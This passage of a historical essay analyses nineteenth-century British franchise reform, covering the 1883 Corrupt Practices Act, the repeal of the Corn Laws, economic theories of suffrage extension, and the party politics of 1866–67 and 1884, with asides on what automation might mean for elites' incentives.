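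The bill still took three attempts. Irish MPs were obstructing parliamentary business, and every MP considered himself an expert on elections. The Commons spent 23 nights on the details in 1883 alone. James wanted up to two years' hard labour for treating but settled for one, because some MPs feared that very harsh penalties would create sympathy for the guilty. Candidates had spent £273,000 on transport in 1880. The ban on paying for voters' transport stayed in the bill, although other MPs worried that it would keep working men from getting to the poll in their dinner hour.

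The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act became law on 25 August 1883. It worked in several ways:

- **Spending limits.** The limit depended on the type and size of the constituency. An English borough candidate could spend £350 if there were up to 2,000 electors. Above that it was £380, plus £30 for each further 1,000. County candidates, who had more ground to cover, could spend roughly twice as much.
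- **Limits on what money could buy.** The Act restricted the number of paid election workers and committee rooms, as well as banning paid transport. Breaking these rules was an "illegal practice" or illegal payment, a new category of offence that did not require anyone to prove a bribe.
- **One agent and one set of accounts.** Each candidate had to name an election agent, who made nearly all the payments and filed a return. Filing a false return became an offence.
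- **Penalties for candidates.** A candidate who was personally guilty of corruption could not sit in the Commons for seven years and could never again stand in the same constituency, as UK Parliament's *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act, 1883* records. If only his agents were guilty he still lost the seat, and he could not stand there for seven years.

Candidates were liable for their agents, and election courts counted almost anyone who worked for a candidate with his approval as his agent. A candidate could therefore lose his seat because a councillor had bribed voters for him, which gave him a strong reason to control his own supporters. In a borough of 10,000 electors, the spending limit was £620, less than half of what one man had given away in Gloucester.

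### What happened to spending and corruption

In November 1883 York held the first English by-election under the new rules. The candidates spent just over a tenth of what the 1880 contest there had cost. Rix (2025), in *A 'revolution' in electioneering?*, gives declared spending for the general elections. The votes in the last column are calculated from her other two figures.

| Election | Declared spending | Cost per vote | Votes implied |
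|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | £1,737,300 | 18s 9d | 1.9 million |
| 1885 | £1,026,646 | 4s 5d | 4.6 million |
| 1892 | £958,532 | 4s 1d | 4.7 million |
| 1906 | £1,166,859 | 4s 1¼d | 5.7 million |

The cost per vote fell by three quarters between 1880 and 1885, mostly because there were two and a half times as many votes, rather than because of the Act. If candidates had spent as much as in 1880, the cost would still have fallen to about 7s 6d per vote. The drop in total spending, about 41 per cent, is a better measure of the Act's effect. It may be an underestimate, because candidates fought more seats in 1885 and had many more voters to reach.

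Corruption also fell, as far as anyone can tell. Courts unseated four MPs after the 1885 election and never more than five after any later election before the First World War. The Act was again not the only cause, because the redistribution of 1885 removed many of the small boroughs where buying a few hundred votes could settle the result. Petitions are also a poor measure of corruption, because they were expensive and unpopular, and if both sides had paid for votes, neither wanted a judge to investigate. About 500 people in Worcester were still involved in corruption in 1906.

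Rich men also found legal ways to spend. MPs "nursed" their constituencies between elections with gifts to churches, cricket clubs and farmers whose cows had died, sometimes spending hundreds of pounds a year. Working men who wanted to stand for Parliament could not match this spending. Outside groups could pay for meetings and posters that helped a candidate without appearing in his accounts. Liberals alleged that the drink trade spent £100,000 on Conservative candidates in 1892, which would be about a tenth of the spending all candidates declared that year.

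### The repeal of the Corn Laws

In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws over the objections of most Conservative MPs, which is hard to explain if landowners were still in charge. The laws taxed imported grain, keeping up the price of the grain that landowners' tenants grew, and helped landowners more than any other tax.

Landowners themselves repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. Businessmen had only about a quarter of the seats even in the Parliament of 1852–57, so they could hardly have outvoted the landowners then. Peel carried repeal with the votes of the Whigs, whose leaders were among the largest landowners, and the Lords passed it too. Repeal also cost landowners less than its opponents had predicted, because wheat prices held up reasonably well for about thirty years, until cheap grain began to arrive from North America in large quantities.

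But the objection is partly right, because the Act of 1832 did take some power from landowners. It brought in voters whom a prime minister had to consider, and it gave seats to the towns that most wanted cheap bread. Before 1832 a Parliament dominated by landowners had imposed the Corn Laws despite loud protests, but by 1846 it was no longer willing to defend them. Landowners still decided who sat in the cabinet, but they could no longer use the government as they liked.

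### What ended landed rule

Allen (2009), in *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy*, dates aristocratic rule from about 1550 to about 1880. Many accounts of its end start with the agricultural depression. From the late 1870s, imported grain drove down prices, farmers could not pay their rents, and landowners lost the income that had supported their position.

The evidence on aristocrats' wealth does not fit this explanation well. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton used official valuations of what hereditary peers left when they died, and found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and had no connection with the price of farmland. The valuations are an imperfect measure because they left out land until 1898. Peers were also the richest landowners and often owned urban property and shares,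 so squires who lived on farm rents may have fared much worse. Still, poverty does not convincingly explain why the great families lost control of politics in the 1880s if they were not poor until the 1920s.

The political changes fit the dates of the landowners' decline better than the depression does. Between 1872 and 1885 landlords lost the power to see how their tenants voted, most of the ways of paying voters, and most of the small boroughs, while farm labourers got the vote. Each loss made the others worse; a labourer's vote in 1884, for example, would have been far more useful to his employer if he had still had to cast it aloud. The depression may have been a lesser cause, since landlords who were short of good tenants couldn't easily threaten the ones they had.

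Besley and colleagues find that aristocrats remained important in British politics well into the democratic period. By the end of the century, successful manufacturers were sending their sons to the same schools as aristocrats and joining the same society, so landowners were less of a separate interest.

### Whether a cheap concession needs any dependence on citizens

The 1832 Act took little power from landowners, which explains why they did not resist it harder but not why they passed it. In February 1830 the Commons voted down a reform that would have taken much less from them, by giving new MPs to just three towns. With so little to lose, landowners might need only a weak motive to accept reform, but something still had to change first, whether that was fear, public opinion or the party in office.

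Reform need not come from rulers' dependence on people's work, armed service or obedience. MPs passed the Act of 1883 largely to save their money and reputations, and they might well have done the same if machines had dug the coal and policed the streets. The same goes for any reform that helps the people who make it. Rulers who needed nobody could still widen the vote to embarrass a rival or satisfy their consciences, if they expected to lose very little by it.

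A concession that those in power expect to lose very little by making may not be worth much to the people who receive it. When Parliament gave the vote to tenants paying at least £50 a year in rent, under open voting, it increased landlords' power. In France, Napoleon III's officials later managed elections in which nearly every man had a vote.

In both cases voters depended on somebody powerful for their living, whereas citizens are supposed to be protected by the powerful depending on them. Automation could make the voters' kind of dependence much worse. British votes became harder to buy and to command partly because people earned more and could find other employers. If machines did the work and most people lived on government payments, then on Aidt and Jensen's reasoning their votes would become cheap to buy again. A secret ballot would protect them only as long as the government chose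 to keep it secret.

More hopefully, a concession that takes little power from a ruling group at first can lead it to give up more later. The peers who gave way over the secret ballot in 1872 faced the government's threat of an election, not a mob, and most of the people who would have voted in that election owed their votes to the Acts of 1832 and 1867.

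## Voters admitted to get better government

A ruling group with little to lose from a wider vote may also have something to gain. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a wider vote might give most existing voters better government, so they might want reform even if people without the vote posed no threat.

In a small electorate, a party can win by giving jobs, contracts and pensions to just over half the voters. In a large one, the same money split among a majority gives each voter much less. The party may then do better to offer a public good, which is a service, such as clean water, that benefits everyone in an area whether or not they paid for it.

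### Why more voters can mean fewer favours

In a simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, a government has 100 units of revenue. It can share the money among chosen voters, or spend it all on sewers worth 1.5 units to each person, however many people there are.

| | 100 voters | 200 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to win | 51 | 101 |
| Favours, per favoured voter | 1.96 | 0.99 |
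| Sewers, per person | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Winning offer | favours | sewers |
| Average for the original 100 voters | 1 | 1.5 |

The average original voter gains half a unit from reform, but 51 of them lose 0.46 each. If the original voters knew in advance who would get the favours, they would reject reform by 51 to 49. They would accept it only if a different 51 might get the favours next time. The example also assumes that the newcomers already paid taxes. If revenue doubled with the electorate, favours would be worth 1.98 each and would win again.

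Lizzeri and Persico give their own example, in which no existing voter loses. Suppose that 200 people have one unit of money each and 100 of them can vote. A public good costs all 200 units and is worth 3 to everybody. If one party promises it, its rival can win by promising slightly more than 3 units to about 66 voters and nothing to anyone else. If all 200 people could vote, 66 votes would not be enough to win, so both parties would offer the public good. The 66 would get 3 as before, and the other 34 original voters would get 3 instead of nothing.

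In their full, more realistic model, two parties announce at the same time how much they will spend on the public good and how much they will pay each group of voters. Voters have party loyalties, and some groups change sides for money more readily than others. The parties compete hardest for the groups that switch easily, and they neglect the public good because they can't aim it at particular voters. A party that promised more of it would please the other side's loyal supporters but win over few of them, and it would lose more votes among the people it had stopped paying. Adding voters makes payments less effective at winning elections, since each payment reaches a smaller share of the electorate, so both parties spend more on the public good.

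Existing voters' support for a wider franchise depends on how much the public good is worth. If it is worth little, they all oppose reform, because newcomers would just take a share of the favours. If it is worth a great deal, the parties spend most of the money on it and can pay only a few groups of swing voters. Everyone else gets no favours and would like more of the public good, so a majority gains from reform, although the best-paid swing voters never do.

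The model assumes that new voters are no easier to win with money than the old ones. Many poor men sold their votes in Victorian boroughs, which casts doubt on this assumption. Lizzeri and Persico reply that an elite can choose whom to admit and would prefer richer people, to whom an extra pound matters less. This argument fits the £10 householders of 1832 much better than the working men of 1867.

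### Cholera, sewers and town councils

This explains British reform only if something made public goods more valuable. Lizzeri and Persico think the growth of the towns did. In the 1820s Bradford grew by 78 per cent and Manchester by 47 per cent, and neither had the drains or clean water for so many people. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics that began in the East End of London travelled west, so the rich could not count on escaping them.

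Most town councils were unfit to respond. Many chose their own members and treated the town's property as their own. Some rented land cheaply to councillors, and others spent the town's money on feasts. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 let people who paid the rates, the local property tax, elect three quarters of the council, and it required councils to use any surplus for the inhabitants' benefit. Joseph Parkes, secretary of the royal commission that preceded the Act, called it "our postscript to the Reform Bills".

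Government spending shifted in the direction Lizzeri and Persico predict. Local government's share of all public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890. Councils asked the Treasury for £11 million in cheap loans for sanitation between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. Spending on the poor fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to under 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

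Part of the shift reflects the shrinking national debt. Social, economic and environmental services rose from 18 per cent of government spending in 1840 to 35 per cent in 1890, while debt payments fell from 42 per cent to 15. Without the debt, the services' share rises only from about 32 per cent to 39. (This is rough, since the published percentages for 1890 add up to 105.)

The rules for poor relief are better evidence. While Parliament was widening the vote for its own elections and for town councils, it narrowed the vote for the bodies that paid out relief. Under Acts of 1818–19 and 1834, a rich property owner could cast up to six votes, and a large tax rise needed the consent of two thirds of owners. Taking away the poor's say over poor relief would be an unlikely first step for an elite that was handing over power to avert a revolt, but it might make sense for one that wanted drains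 and didn't want to pay for welfare.

Reformers also seem to have blamed small electorates for waste. In 1822 Russell gave the Commons a count of how MPs had voted on spending he thought wasteful. Among members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people, 19 had supported it and one had opposed it. Among members for boroughs with over 5,000 people, 47 had supported it and 66 had opposed it. Russell decided what counted as waste, but the difference is large.

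It is less clear that anyone passed the 1832 Act to get sewers. The politicians whom Lizzeri and Persico quote complain about patronage and misused funds, but none mentions drains or water. Most MPs who voted for the Act were landowners, with estates far from the slums of Manchester. The results also came slowly. Chapman (2015) finds in *Death or taxes?* that fewer than half of English and Welsh towns were spending anything on sewers by 1872. Lizzeri and Persico do not claim that their theory is a complete explanation, and they expect that fear of revolution mattered too.

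### Towns where poorer voters meant less spending

In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, the economist Jonathan Chapman compares 150 towns from 1867 to 1900 to test whether having more voters led councils to spend more. The share of men who could vote for the council varied widely between towns, partly by accident. For example, many poor tenants paid their rates through their landlord, and whether this entitled them to vote depended on local officials who did not answer to the council.

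Chapman finds that spending on public goods was highest where about half of adult men could vote, after allowing for lasting differences between towns, national trends, population growth and overcrowding. Where more men could vote, spending was lower by up to a quarter of what the median town spent per head, and taxes were lower by up to 15 per cent. He also finds that where reforms between 1869 and 1878 raised the share of poor voters by making it easier for poor tenants to vote, taxes and spending grew more slowly than in other towns.

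A later reform had a similar effect. Until 1894, wealthier residents of some towns had several votes each in council elections. Parliament then gave every household one vote and introduced the secret ballot. In *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (2018), Chapman compares changes in spending in these towns with changes in towns that already had the more democratic system. The newly democratic towns spent less on water supply and other public goods than they would have if they had followed the other towns' trend. The effect was largest where power passed from the middle class to the poor.

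The likely reason is that councils raised most of their money from a property tax at a single rate, which nearly every household was expected to pay. A labourer who was short of food might reasonably prefer keeping a few shillings to getting a sewer. The rich also had reason to vote against spending, because they paid the most. People in the middle wanted the most public goods, so giving them the vote raised spending, while giving it to the poor lowered it.

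In *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) get nearly the opposite result. Using figures for about 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886, they find that spending fell as the vote widened to about 40 per cent of men and rose after that. They think rich townsmen led the campaign for sanitation and shopkeepers resisted the cost. Chapman reran their analysis and attributes the disagreement to his larger dataset. His annual figures are probably the better guide, but on either account a wider vote could lead to worse sanitation.

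Sanitary spending may also have grown late in the century because Parliament put more pressure on towns to act in the 1870s. Borrowing costs may be another reason, since Chapman finds in *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* that councils facing higher interest rates invested less.

These results weaken Lizzeri and Persico's explanation of 1867 more than their explanation of 1832. Chapman agrees that middle-class voters like those of 1832 wanted more public goods, but many of the new voters of 1867 were poor. The theory could still hold if MPs wrongly expected poor voters to support better services, but there is little evidence that MPs made this mistake. Chapman suggests instead that some of the rich welcomed poor voters as allies against high taxes. He offers Disraeli's support for the 1867 Act as an example but does not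 show that Disraeli saw poor voters this way.

### A police force that taxpayers would pay for

Policing was the first public good to arrive after 1832. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that this timing was connected to the reform. Landowners had long opposed professional police because they feared that the king would control them, as kings did on the continent. They relied instead on part-time cavalry, unpaid service and private associations that paid to prosecute thieves.

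The Whigs dealt with this fear by weakening the Crown. An Act of 1831 put all civil spending under Parliament's control. Until then, the monarch had received a grant for life and spent it freely, often on rewarding loyal MPs. The Reform Act then reduced the influence of the Crown and its allies over elections and gave the vote to more property owners. Cox and colleagues compare these voters to shareholders, who put money into a company because they can vote on how it is run. The Municipal Corporations Act repeated the bargain in the towns, giving elected councils control of the budget and requiring them to set up a police force. In 81 boroughs that set one up in 1836, policing accounted for 23 per cent of the next year's spending, which implies that it raised the total by about 30 per cent.

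In this account, the elite did not have to choose between reform and repression, because it widened the vote partly so that it could afford more repression. Cox and colleagues use the Swing riots to test whether local disorder made elites want reform, as a concession, or tougher policing:

- **Police budgets.** Towns where the authorities had caught at least one rioter within 10 km later spent about 35 per cent more per head on their new police than other towns did. The difference is only borderline significant, though it is clearer for towns with more than seven captured rioters nearby.
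- **The fall of Wellington.** In November 1830 the Commons brought down his government by voting for an inquiry into the Crown's finances. County MPs were more likely to support the motion if their county had seen more rioting, but there was no such pattern among borough MPs. The leader of the Tory rebels, Sir Edward Knatchbull, opposed parliamentary reform.
- **Support for reform.** Constituencies near riots sent no more petitions for reform than others. Nor did county MPs who had seen more riots talk more about disorder when they debated it.

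So riots seem to have made local elites want repression, and there is little sign that they wanted to make concessions. This suggests another explanation for the Whigs' gains near the riots in 1831, since voters may have been rewarding the government for putting them down.

Places that caught more rioters may already have been keener on law enforcement, which would also explain their bigger police budgets. Like Aidt and Franck's study of MPs, these comparisons would also miss a nationwide fear of revolution. People who wanted order may not have supported the Reform Act as a way to get police, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that police reform was not much discussed in the 1831 election. A wider vote made it easier to create police forces, but it wasn't essential. London got its police in 1829, under the old franchise, after Parliament reassured taxpayers by giving the force a separate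 treasurer and checking his accounts every year.

### Whether machines would remove the motive

In Lizzeri and Persico's model, people without votes have no power over the elite, but a majority of the elite might still want to enfranchise them to stop politicians from buying the support of a few swing voters. In theory, then, this motive would remain even if machines could do the work of the people without votes, replace them as soldiers and make their riots harmless.

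Widening the vote can improve government only where elections are contested. A patron whose candidate has no opponent doesn't have to offer voters favours or public works such as drains, and adding more voters won't change that unless somebody stands against his candidate.

The model also applies only if the elite cannot buy the service privately. Victorian merchants could move to a suburb, but they still had to do business in a city with cholera. If machines could cheaply purify the water, treat the sick and guard the houses of everyone who could pay, the rich would have much less reason to care whether the public supply worked. Automation could therefore remove the elite's motive for widening the vote, even though labor is not part of the model.

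Automated administration might give the elite another way to end patronage. If the elite could use it to award jobs and contracts by fixed rules, they would not need extra voters to keep politicians honest. Britain went some way towards such rules between the first two Reform Acts. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 led to reforms that eventually ended politicians' control over civil service appointments. People who profit from favours would resist fixed rules, but they would also resist a wider franchise.

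The bargain over policing is more fragile because it depends on taxes. The Whigs needed property owners to pay for constables. A government with its own revenue and machines to do the policing would not have to offer anyone the vote in exchange for taxes. Property owners would have even more reason to worry about who commanded the police, since machines would carry out even unlawful orders. But they would want control for themselves, not for their servants, and they could no longer get it by refusing to pay.

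## Party rivalry in 1866–67 and 1884

Politicians may also widen the vote to beat their rivals. In 1866 the Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal reform bill, and a year later a Conservative government without a majority in the Commons passed a much wider one. If it did so to win elections or keep the Liberals out of office, the reform may not have depended on fear of the people who gained the vote.

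### The Liberal bill of 1866

Four reform bills had failed between 1852 and 1860. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded from 1859 to 1865 to keep reform out of Parliament. That can't be quite right, because Palmerston's own government introduced the 1860 bill. But for the next five years, neither leader tried to offer more reform than the other.

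Palmerston died in October 1865, and Earl Russell, the former Lord John, succeeded him. In March 1866 Gladstone, who led the Liberals in the Commons, proposed to lower the borough threshold from £10 a year to £7. He calculated that this would add about 156,000 voters.

About 50 Liberal MPs, whose best speaker was Robert Lowe, thought this too generous. Their opponents called them Adullamites, after the cave in the Bible where David gathered the discontented. In June they joined the Conservatives to carry an amendment by 315 votes to 304. It would have measured houses by their rateable value, the valuation for local taxes, instead of their rent. Rateable values were usually lower than rents, so fewer men would have qualified.

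They were also inconsistent from place to place, as Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, had himself told the House in 1859. Cox, in *A History of Reform Bills of 1866 and 1867*, quotes his example of Boston in Lincolnshire, where one parish valued houses at half their true value and another at two thirds. An £8 rating would have taken the vote from 400 of the town's electors. In 1866 Disraeli supported the principle he had called unjust, and it brought down the government. (Cox was a barrister who wrote in 1868, and much of his book is a case against Disraeli.)

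Russell resigned. Derby became prime minister, with Disraeli as chancellor of the exchequer and about 290 MPs against 360.

### Hyde Park and the first Conservative plans

Two organisations were campaigning for reform outside Parliament. The National Reform Union, founded in 1864, was mostly middle-class. The Reform League, founded in 1865, had many more working-class members and wanted votes for all men and a secret ballot. On 23 July 1866, a few weeks after Derby took office, the League tried to hold a meeting in Hyde Park. The government had banned the meeting and the police had shut the gates, but the crowd pushed over the railings, and scuffles continued in the park for several days.

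Large reform meetings continued through the autumn and winter, during a sharp economic downturn. In February 1867 Disraeli offered the Commons a set of general resolutions instead of a bill. When those failed, he proposed a cautious scheme but soon dropped it. Three secretaries of state resigned over his next plan.

### How the safeguards fell

In March 1867 Disraeli introduced a bill that offered the borough vote to any male householder who personally paid his rates, with no £10 or £7 threshold. Cox calculates that it would have added only 118,400 borough voters, fewer than Gladstone's bill, although it sounded very generous.

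The main reason was the "compound householder", a tenant whose landlord paid the rates for him, usually at a discount, and recovered the money through the rent. He could vote under Disraeli's bill only if he left this arrangement and paid the full rate himself. There were 476,593 compound householders in houses worth less than £10 a year. Some towns, such as Manchester, used the system and others, such as Liverpool, did not, so two men in identical houses could have had quite different chances of voting.

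The bill lost its main safeguards over about two months:

| Safeguard | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A second vote for borough householders who paid enough direct tax | The government abandoned it in March |
| Two years' residence in a borough | The Commons cut it to one year on 2 May |
| No vote for lodgers | MPs added a vote for lodgers who paid £10 a year |
| Personal payment of rates, which excluded most compound householders | The government accepted an amendment abolishing compounding on 17 May |
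| A £15 threshold for county occupiers | £12 by the end of May |

Disraeli won the first major contest. On 12 April Gladstone proposed that a man should qualify for the vote whether he or his landlord paid the rates, and lost by 310 to 289. About 40 Liberals sided with the government, roughly 25 of them Adullamites and about a dozen Radicals who thought they could make Disraeli's bill far more democratic than Gladstone wanted.

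The Radicals had good reason to think so. Gladstone had wanted a line, at about £5, below which householders would neither pay rates nor vote. He had to drop the idea after some 45 Liberals met in the Commons tea room and refused to support it. Disraeli needed Liberal votes for anything he did, and he could seek them from MPs who wanted a narrower franchise than Gladstone did or from those who wanted a wider one.

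Gladstone then announced that he was withdrawing his other amendments. People took this to mean that he had given up, and by 7 May his supporters had held meetings in about fifty places, from Liverpool and Birmingham to Llechryd and Kelvedon. On 2 May the Commons cut the residence requirement, which Disraeli had earlier said the government could not go on without.

On 6 May the Reform League met in Hyde Park again. The government had tried to forbid the meeting and had police and troops ready but did not use them, and a crowd of perhaps 100,000 or more gathered peacefully. ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative activists, calls home secretary Spencer Walpole's handling of the meeting inept. Walpole resigned soon afterwards.

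Disraeli gave no sign of retreat over the next week. On 9 May he called repealing the compounding laws "rash counsel", and the Commons voted again, by a larger majority than in April, to make compound householders pay the full rate. On 11 May about 360 people visited Gladstone with addresses from the meetings. They included 17 MPs, 24 clergymen and many wealthy manufacturers. Two days later Disraeli called them "spouters of stale sedition".

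Then, on 17 May, a Liberal backbencher, Grosvenor Hodgkinson, moved that only the occupier of a house in a parliamentary borough should pay its rates. This would end compounding, so nearly half a million more men could qualify to vote. Hansard records that Disraeli accepted the idea and said the government would have recommended it long ago if it had been "masters of the situation". That morning the government had sent its MPs an urgent request to attend, which Cox takes as proof that it had meant to fight the motion. Viscount Cranborne, one of the three ministers who had resigned, complained that the House had been given less than three hours to think about the change.

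The House adopted the amendment on 20 May without a vote. Cox estimates that it added about 309,000 borough voters to the 118,400 in the original bill, and he reaches a similar total by a second method. At the end of the month The Spectator's *News of the Week* described the result as "household suffrage pure and simple".

Cox also accuses Disraeli of trying to undo the amendment a few days later by drafting clauses that let landlords and tenants agree to keep compounding. Cox had reason to worry, since a landlord could have pressed his tenants to agree. But the clauses are poor evidence that Disraeli meant to undo the amendment, because on 17 May Gladstone himself had praised a similar exception as an improvement on Hodgkinson's wording.

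### Calculation or pressure

Historians who stress party tactics have plenty of evidence from these years. Gertrude Himmelfarb argues that politicians extended the vote because they hoped the new voters would reward them for it. Maurice Cowling puts more weight on fear of the other party. He argues that Conservative MPs supported Disraeli in 1867 because, if he failed, the Liberals would return to office and pass a reform on their own terms.

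Lowe made a similar complaint at the time. On 20 May he told the Commons that it no longer had a party of attack and a party of resistance, only "two parties of competition" bidding for popular support. He thought some Conservatives hoped that poorer voters would counteract the middle class, which had always opposed the party. He also said the House was letting household suffrage through because MPs were tired of the subject, dreaded an election, and did not want to offend men who would probably soon have votes. This last motive could operate without riots, because once the new voters looked likely to get in, an MP on record against them risked losing their support.

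Cox objects that Gladstone was hardly bidding for popularity when he proposed to exclude the poorest householders. The objection is fair, but it applies only to Gladstone and only to the spring. The tea-room Liberals had already shown that his party would not let him keep resisting.

By contrast, the labour historian Royden Harrison argues that by 1867 the working class had become respectable enough for Parliament to give it the vote safely, and strong enough to make refusal dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that pressure from outside Parliament was decisive. They point to the economic downturn and the Hyde Park disturbances of 1866, and quote the historian G. R. Searle's view that the agitation helped persuade Derby's government to pass "any Reform Bill" quickly.

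The dates give Harrison some support, since the government backed down in Hyde Park on 6 May and accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days later. But the residence requirement had already gone four days before the Hyde Park meeting. Between the meeting and the amendment, the government also fought and won a vote against enfranchising compound householders on easier terms, so if the meeting frightened Disraeli, it did not change his position immediately.

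The two leaders' speeches in the Commons do little to settle why Disraeli gave way. Gladstone, who was trying to get the amendment accepted, said on 17 May that he dreaded people meeting "in thousands in every part of the country" to protest against Parliament. Disraeli dismissed talk of a dangerous public mood as monstrous exaggeration, but having just given way, he would have wanted to deny that he had been frightened. He was franker in a letter to his colleague Gathorne Hardy the next day, writing that the concession would both end the agitation and finish off Gladstone.

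The agitation probably explains why a Conservative government that had just helped to defeat one reform bill felt it had to introduce another. It explains much less about how far the Act went. A government that only wanted to calm the country could have tried something close to Gladstone's £7 bill, which the reformers had been prepared to accept the year before, although their demands had since grown and this might not have been enough. The extra voters came from bargaining in the Commons, where a minority government could survive by giving Radicals what Gladstone would not. Dasgupta and Ziblatt's bond yields also suggest that investors were calmer than in 1832.

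Peaceful meetings could also put electoral pressure on MPs. Many of the manufacturers and clergymen who called on Gladstone were presumably voters already, and they could oppose their own MPs at the next election.

### The Conservative defeat of 1868

Acemoglu and Robinson reject the party explanation because the Conservatives lost the first election under the new franchise, in 1868. They also argue that Disraeli should have expected this. The Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong.

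The result of 1868 is weak evidence of what Disraeli intended, since politicians often misjudge elections, and he may not have misjudged this one badly. The Conservatives had not won a majority since 1841 and had lost by about 70 seats in 1865. In 1868 they lost by somewhat more than 100. A party that keeps losing under the existing rules does not risk much by changing them, and in 1874 the Conservatives won a majority with the electorate they had created.

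The figures of 145 and 45 per cent also refer to voters, not seats. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, 600 of them Liberal, and elects two Liberal MPs. If its electorate grows to 2,450 and every new voter is a Liberal, it still elects two Liberal MPs. Adding voters in towns the Conservatives had already lost did not hurt the party unless those towns also gained seats, and Disraeli kept the movement of seats to a minimum. He also kept a much higher threshold for voting in the counties, where new voters could have taken seats from his party.

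Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that he limited his losses in this way, which they think shows that both parties considered reform inevitable and wanted only to shape it to their advantage. But a politician could consider reform inevitable without believing in a threat of revolution. A Conservative who expected the Liberals to pass a bill as soon as they returned to office would have behaved the same way.

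They add that the Liberals lost the 1885 election after passing their own reform. In fact, the Liberals won about 70 more seats than the Conservatives but fell short of a majority.

### Choosing the voters

In *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, Llavador and Oxoby (2004) model parties that use the franchise to get the policies they want. The elite is split between two economic interests, such as land and industry, and each has its own party. The party in power can give the vote to people whose interests are close to its supporters'.

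Suppose 52 of a country's 100 voters depend on farming and want high grain prices, while 48 depend on factories and want low ones. The industrial party has won office by luck and expects to lose next time. If it gives the vote to 20 mill workers, 15 of whom want low prices, industry will have 63 votes and farming 57. Agreeing with most of the workers about grain prices gives the party enough reason to enfranchise them, even if it neither fears them nor cares about their rights.

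Llavador and Oxoby find that a country gets both democracy and economic growth if its elite is divided in this way, its landowners are not too strong politically, and it has enough industrial workers. If the elite is united or the landowners are too strong, the result is a stagnant autocracy. With too few industrial workers, the vote may still spread, but in a way that holds back growth. They support this with the histories of eleven countries.

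Britain had a divided elite and plenty of industrial workers in 1867, but landowners still filled most of the cabinet, and their party, the Conservatives, gave factory workers the vote. The model could accommodate this if the party expected working men to side with it against Liberal employers, as Lowe said some Conservatives did. The 1884 reform fits the model more naturally, because the Liberals passed it and the new voters were likely to support them.

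### What MPs wanted

Basu and colleagues use 300 Commons votes from between 1830 and 1918 to estimate how many men each MP would ideally have enfranchised. For 34 of these votes, they worked out what share of men could vote at the time and what share could have voted if the motion had passed. When MPs voted on the Chartist petition of 1839, for example, 19.4 per cent of men had the vote and the Chartists wanted practically all men to have it, which Basu and colleagues count as 99 per cent. The halfway point is 59.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues assume that MPs who voted for the petition wanted a larger share of men than that to have the vote, and that MPs who voted against it wanted a smaller share.

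They then use these answers to compare MPs who never sat together. The halfway point for a similar motion in 1909 was about 79 per cent, so an MP who voted against the Chartists, and therefore wanted less than 59 per cent, would presumably have opposed the later motion too.

On these estimates, from the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted to enfranchise a share of men at least 50 percentage points larger than otherwise similar Conservatives. The median Liberal favoured giving the vote to over 60 per cent of men in the 1850s and about 80 per cent by 1884, while the median Conservative's position hardly changed. Whatever their party, MPs from places with very unequal earnings wanted a franchise about 10 points smaller than MPs from very equal places. Party therefore mattered much more than inequality, which fits Basu and colleagues' view that politicians think first about who will vote for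 them.

The estimates also help to explain what happened in 1866. Around that time, the estimates for the middle half of Liberal MPs ranged from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent, so Gladstone had to satisfy MPs who disagreed with each other almost as much as the two parties did.

They leave 1867 a puzzle, because MPs who wanted a very narrow franchise supported a government that doubled the number of voters. The method can't show whether those MPs changed their minds, since it assumes that each MP had the same preference throughout his career. It also relies on recorded votes, and Hodgkinson's amendment, the largest single extension of the franchise in 1867, passed without one. But Cowling, using other evidence, reaches a similar view of the MPs, writing that Gladstone and Disraeli were pushing members into something "they had no desire to do". If most Conservatives disliked the reform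 and let it through anyway, they more likely did so to keep their party in office than because Disraeli had persuaded them.

### The reform of 1884

In 1884 the Liberals wanted a wider franchise and had a majority in the Commons. Gladstone's government proposed to give county householders the vote on the same terms as borough householders, and the Commons passed the bill comfortably. The Liberals expected farm labourers and miners to vote for them.

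Gladstone had left the redistribution of seats for a later bill. This alarmed Lord Salisbury, who as Viscount Cranborne had resigned over reform in 1867 and now led the Conservatives in the House of Lords. If an election were held with the new voters and the old constituencies, his party might lose heavily in the counties and get nothing in return, and the winners would then draw the new constituencies. In July the Lords voted by 205 to 146 not to proceed with the franchise bill until they had seen the redistribution plan.

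The Liberals responded by demonstrating against the peers through the summer and autumn. Tens of thousands of people marched through London to Hyde Park on 21 July. In October a Liberal crowd broke up a Conservative rally at Aston Park in Birmingham. Radicals talked of abolishing the House of Lords or taking away its veto.

Queen Victoria urged the leaders to negotiate. In November Salisbury and Sir Stafford Northcote, the Conservative leader in the Commons, met Gladstone and two of his ministers privately and agreed on the main features of the new electoral map. The Lords then passed the franchise bill, which became law in December, and Parliament passed the agreed redistribution in 1885.

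Salisbury's main gain was the single-member constituency. Imagine a large town with 22,000 Liberal voters and 18,000 Conservatives, most of the Conservatives in the suburbs. If the whole town elects four MPs together and everyone votes for a full party list, all four will be Liberals. If it is divided into four districts of 10,000, the result may be quite different:

| District | Liberals | Conservatives | Winner |
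|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, east | 7,000 | 3,000 | Liberal |
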